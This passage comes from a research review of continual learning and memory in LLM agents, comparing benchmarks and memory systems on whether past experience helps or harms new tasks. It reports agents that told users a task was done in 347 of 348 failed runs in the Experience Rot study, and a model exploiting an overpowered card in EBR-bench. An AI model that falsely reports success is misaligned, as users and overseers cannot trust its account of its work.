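The conclusion holds for ACE and notes, but Mem0 did as well as plain context. The results for individual sequences weaken the conclusion further, because plain context had the largest gain of the five systems only on the radio channels, where its lead was large enough to raise its average. With another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, notes gained 9.4% and plain context 6.2%. A fairer summary is that none of the more elaborate systems was reliably better than plain context.

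Experience also did harm. Of the 72 combinations of system and sequence, 16 had a negative gain, all of them in poker, bug fixing or the clinical studies. Many of these losses are small enough to be noise. The largest isn't. In poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with notes won about 202 big blinds less over 120 hands than it did when it started every hand with no memory, which is a loss of about a quarter of its headroom. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.)

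Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early, wrong beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were incorrect. But some agents revised or dropped their beliefs too readily. In the furniture sequence, one agent decided that it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. Its overall score fell only slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936. It then decided that it had forecast too few, and predicted growth of about 16% a year, up to 580. In the clinical sequence, an agent had useful findings from earlier studies in its notes but judged that they didn't apply, and submitted identical survival estimates for 28 groups of patients.

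Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, as stored on 25 November 2026, lists twelve systems, and the newest model among them is Claude Opus 4.7. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) has results for some newer models. With all experience in a single context, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.043 in normalised reward over its reset run, and Claude Opus 5 lost 0.029. When the system routed experience instead, the gains were 0.307 and 0.193. So on these tasks, a stronger model didn't make an unsorted history useful, and most of the benefit came from choosing which earlier tasks to show the model.

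The sequences are also short. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) argues that plain context can't remain the best method over a long deployment, because each further question takes more compute as the transcript that stores the knowledge grows.

Some benchmarks with "continual learning" in their names don't measure forward transfer. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives agents 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels. Allowing a second attempt with feedback after a failure raised the median completion rate by 5.3 percentage points, but that gain comes from retrying the same level rather than from experience on earlier tasks.

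### Practising one board game

Replaying the same game is the nearest form of transfer, because the source and target tasks are identical. An agent that can't improve by replaying a game is unlikely to benefit from tasks that are only related. But improving at one game is weak evidence that an agent would learn a different game faster.

The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark EBR-bench on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is too obscure for models to have memorised and needs little spatial reasoning. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the benchmark. Agents can score up to 21 objectives, which they must discover themselves, and can take notes between plays.

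*AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports the first results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which played up to 30 times and were told that only the last fifth of their plays counted. Their scores didn't improve and stayed far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. Newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

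Much of the problem was *fatigue*, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than 8. They also tried few of the possible decks, although a strong deck might score twice as much as a weak one.

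A strategy guide written with an experienced player's advice added 2 to 3.5 objectives, and a more detailed guide later added more. Human knowledge helped more than the agents' own practice. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found the same ranking in a different setting, where an agent built on Mistral Large succeeded on 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with its own experience and 17.0% with instruction.

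Epoch AI then changed the test to add a proper baseline. An agent plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two plays. In a separate run, the same model gets only two plays and is told to score as high as it can right away. The *learning score* is the difference between the two results. Both results are the better of two plays, so luck should raise them about equally.

When an outside auditor reviewed EBR-bench in July 2026, learning scores were zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, Claude Opus 5.5 scored five more objectives with ten plays than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models scored two to three more. Five objectives is almost a quarter of the maximum, so models can now improve with practice at this game.

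Epoch AI also had to ban one powerful card from the game after GPT-6 Astra found a way to exploit it. Epoch AI reported in October that the model had a perfect score in over half of its attempts because of this exploit. The card lets a player avoid most of the planning that the benchmark is meant to test. The best human player had used it too.

For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its creators' personal and professional networks and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for high scores. Two dropped out. The others could play up to ten times through a text interface like the agents', and their last two plays were scored. The top human score was 21 out of 21. Since GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best.

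It is harder to compare how fast people and models learn. Nobody can erase a person's memory of the game, so Epoch AI measures a person's improvement as the better score from their last two plays minus the better score from their first two. People knew that their first plays didn't count, so they might have tried less at first and appeared to improve more, but Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found that they tried hard from the start.

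The auditor, Generality Labs, which Epoch AI had hired, praised the game as a test but thought that the set-up held back the agents' learning. Epoch AI responded to its suggestions as follows:

| Suggestion | Response |
|---|---|
| Test agents without notes, or without *compaction* (replacing a long context with a summary) | Partly adopted. The two-play run leaves little time for either to help. |
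| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined. Keeping good notes is part of the test. |
| Allow many more plays | Tried with 18 plays, then dropped, because they cost much more and changed little. |
| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fit the game | Declined. Coping with compaction is part of the test. |
| Use the same compaction method for all models | Declined. Epoch AI wanted each model to run as its users would run it. |

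Epoch AI accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models could learn. Starting compaction earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 12. A learning score therefore depends on the note-taking and compaction set-up as well as the model.

### One test task, different histories

To find out which experience helps, an experimenter has to vary the experience while keeping the new task the same. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 120 programming tasks and 120 tasks that require using tools over several turns.

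They first estimated which tasks help which others. For each ordered pair, they gave a model the first task as a worked example and measured how much its score on the second changed. Three models each voted on whether the effect was positive, negative or zero, and two matching votes decided the label. This gave a clear label to about 85% of the 14,280 pairs in each set. On programming tasks, the labels still predicted whether examples would help or hurt when several were combined. Between 3 and 12 helpful examples raised scores by 9 to 14 points, and the same number of harmful ones lowered them by 10 to 16.

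Each test sequence then runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts a *probe task* with an empty memory.
2. It works through five helpful tasks as a warm-up and attempts the probe again.
3. It works through 100 more tasks, of which 70% are helpful in one condition and harmful in the other. The probe returns after every 6 to 12 tasks.

Attempts at the probe never enter the agent's memory, so any change in its score must come from the other tasks or from chance. Forward transfer is the average score on the probes in step 3 minus the score in step 1. This is the zero-shot measure (a) with the agent's own starting point as the baseline. Eight memory systems, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave these results in percentage points:

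| System | What it stores | Programming, mostly helpful | Programming, mostly harmful | Tool use, mostly helpful | Tool use, mostly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 RAG | Transcripts | +0.7 | +5.1 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Transcripts | +4.6 | +7.0 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Clin | Causal rules | +3.2 | +7.0 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| AWM | Workflows | −4.7 | −8.4 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| SimpleMem | Condensed guidance | +1.4 | +5.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
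| MemRL | Records weighted by usefulness | +0.8 | +5.4 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| AutoSkill | Skills | +6.7 | +6.7 | −5.1 | −3.9 |
| SkillClaw | Skills | −1.9 | −4.7 | −0.8 | −1.2 |

On programming, six of the eight systems seem to have gained at least as much from a harmful history as from a helpful one. The other scores explain this. Yang and colleagues also report how far the later probes rose above the score after the warm-up, and how far they fell below it. Together with forward transfer, these give the gain from the warm-up itself. For BGE-M3 RAG on programming, it works out like this:

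| | Mostly helpful | Mostly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the warm-up | +6.0 | +20.0 |
| Average change after the warm-up | −5.3 | −14.9 |
| Forward transfer | +0.7 | +5.1 |

The mostly harmful history lowered scores almost three times as much as the mostly helpful one, but it started from a much larger gain after the warm-up. Both conditions used the same kind of warm-up, so the probe tasks probably differed in how much they could benefit from it. The change in score after the warm-up is therefore a fairer way to compare the two histories than the two columns of forward transfer. By the end, all eight systems had fallen below their post-warm-up scores with the mostly harmful history, and five had done so with the mostly helpful one.

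The best form of memory depended on the type of task. AutoSkill transferred the most on programming when the history was mostly helpful, but the least on tool use. The few positive results on tool use came from systems that store rules, workflows or condensed guidance, and none was above 2 points.

In a smaller experiment on programming, the agent attempted the probe three times, working on five other tasks between attempts. Five helpful tasks improved the next score for all eight systems. Five harmful ones lowered it for four systems, by up to 14.7 points, while the other four still improved. When helpful tasks followed harmful ones, seven of the eight recovered. Recent experience appears to matter more than total experience, much as it does in the formula for linear regression.

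Yang and colleagues then added a filter, a model call before each task that decides whether to keep the retrieved memories as they are, replace them with a short summary or leave them out. Across three systems, the two kinds of task and both histories, the filter reduced forgetting in all 12 comparisons and improved forward transfer in 10. But it lowered AutoSkill's average score on programming by 2 to 3 points. These results all come from a single underlying model, and the same histories may affect other models differently.

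### How retrieved memories do harm

Agents with memory systems often do no better than agents without memory. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested five existing memory systems on 301 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires multi-step reasoning and tool use. An agent using the model GPT-5.6 Luna answered 145 questions correctly without memory and 126 to 143 with the existing systems, depending on which one it used. With the paper's own system, which also draws on other agents' experience, it answered 157 correctly.

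Memory didn't hurt in every case. With a different model, one of the five memory systems beat the no-memory baseline by about one percentage point, and on simulated household tasks three of the five beat it. The smaller losses could also be due to chance, since the best of the five was only two questions behind the baseline on GAIA.

Li and colleagues also let agents go through 165 questions three times, and the share solved at least once rose from 56% to 75%. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that memory helped. A cumulative total can't fall, and they gave the agent without memory just one attempt.

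The results for coding agents are similar. In *REM* (2026), an agent solved 23 of 99 tasks without memory and 22 to 24 when it received summaries or transcripts of past work, even when the transcript was labelled as relevant. With a relevant transcript, the agent took 50 steps instead of 70, but it used more text and submitted more patches that couldn't be applied. It apparently relied on the transcript instead of exploring the code. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that condensed memories beat raw transcripts on some web tasks, but that several memory methods did worse on tool use than retrieving the most similar transcripts.

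Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, studied why memories sometimes hurt. They gave a coding agent three memories per task, always from benchmarks other than the one it was working on. The memories helped on average, and when they were general lessons, success across six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting the code before editing it and testing afterwards. Reusing an algorithm accounted for only 5.5% of the gains.

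Kim and colleagues then examined tasks that the agent solved without memory and failed with it. They describe three types of failure:

- In *domain-mismatched anchoring*, a memory looks similar to the new task but has a different structure, and the agent starts from the wrong assumptions. One agent applied a way of writing files in the language R to a C++ program.
- In *false validation confidence*, a memory about testing leads the agent to trust its own superficial checks, and it overlooks part of what the task requires.
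- In *misapplied best practice*, the agent follows a procedure that worked before even though the new task calls for something else.

Specific memories were riskier than general ones. Raw transcripts raised the average score by only about one point and lowered the score on two of the six benchmarks. On one task, the agent got errors because it copied commands from a transcript that didn't fit the new environment.

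In Kim and colleagues' study, choosing memories with a language model worked less well than choosing them by text similarity. Picking the three memories with the most similar text gave 63.0% on three of the benchmarks, against 58.4% without memory. Letting a language model choose the three most useful of 20 candidates gave only 59.8%. But Yang and colleagues' filter mostly helped. One difference is that their filter can reject every memory, while the model in Kim and colleagues' test always had to pick three. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results.

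Memories can also be too specific to the conditions that produced them. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave agents demonstrations of routes through a simulated warehouse in *MemTransfer*. Agents that stored the full demonstrations succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases from the original starting point, but their success rate fell by 48 to 49 percentage points when they started somewhere else. Replacing half of the relevant demonstrations with ones from other tasks also lowered their success rate.

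Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, refined a written procedure for handling PDF files using tasks from one job at a time. Performance on that job improved by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists, but fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points when they used each procedure for the other job. Refining procedures on more varied experience increased the gains on new tasks for three of the five systems tested, in one case from −1.4 to +18.0 points.

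### When the experience is out of date

Even an accurate, relevant memory can do harm if the world has since changed. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with a simple calendar, a task list and a mail service. An agent first completed one task, such as scheduling a meeting. One detail of the service then changed without notice. For example, the field for participants might now be "guests" instead of "attendees", or the highest priority might now be 4 instead of 1. The service still accepted requests in the old form without an error, but it ignored the unknown field or misread the number.

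In one version of the experiment, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, because their default guess was often right. Agents with valid experience succeeded in 100%. Agents with experience from before the change succeeded in 23%, 40 points below agents without experience.

Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded 26% to 49% of the time, compared with 88% to 100% for agents with no experience. At most 6% of the experienced agents still searched the documentation before their first request, and they were as confident when their experience was outdated as when it was valid. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

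The failure appeared with every form of memory that Xu and colleagues tried, including conversation history, notes, retrieved records and skills, and it got worse with more earlier tasks. Announcing the update hardly helped. Checking the stored result after each request helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. When the researchers wrote an earlier task themselves and included one such check, most of the harm disappeared, because the agents copied the check along with the request.
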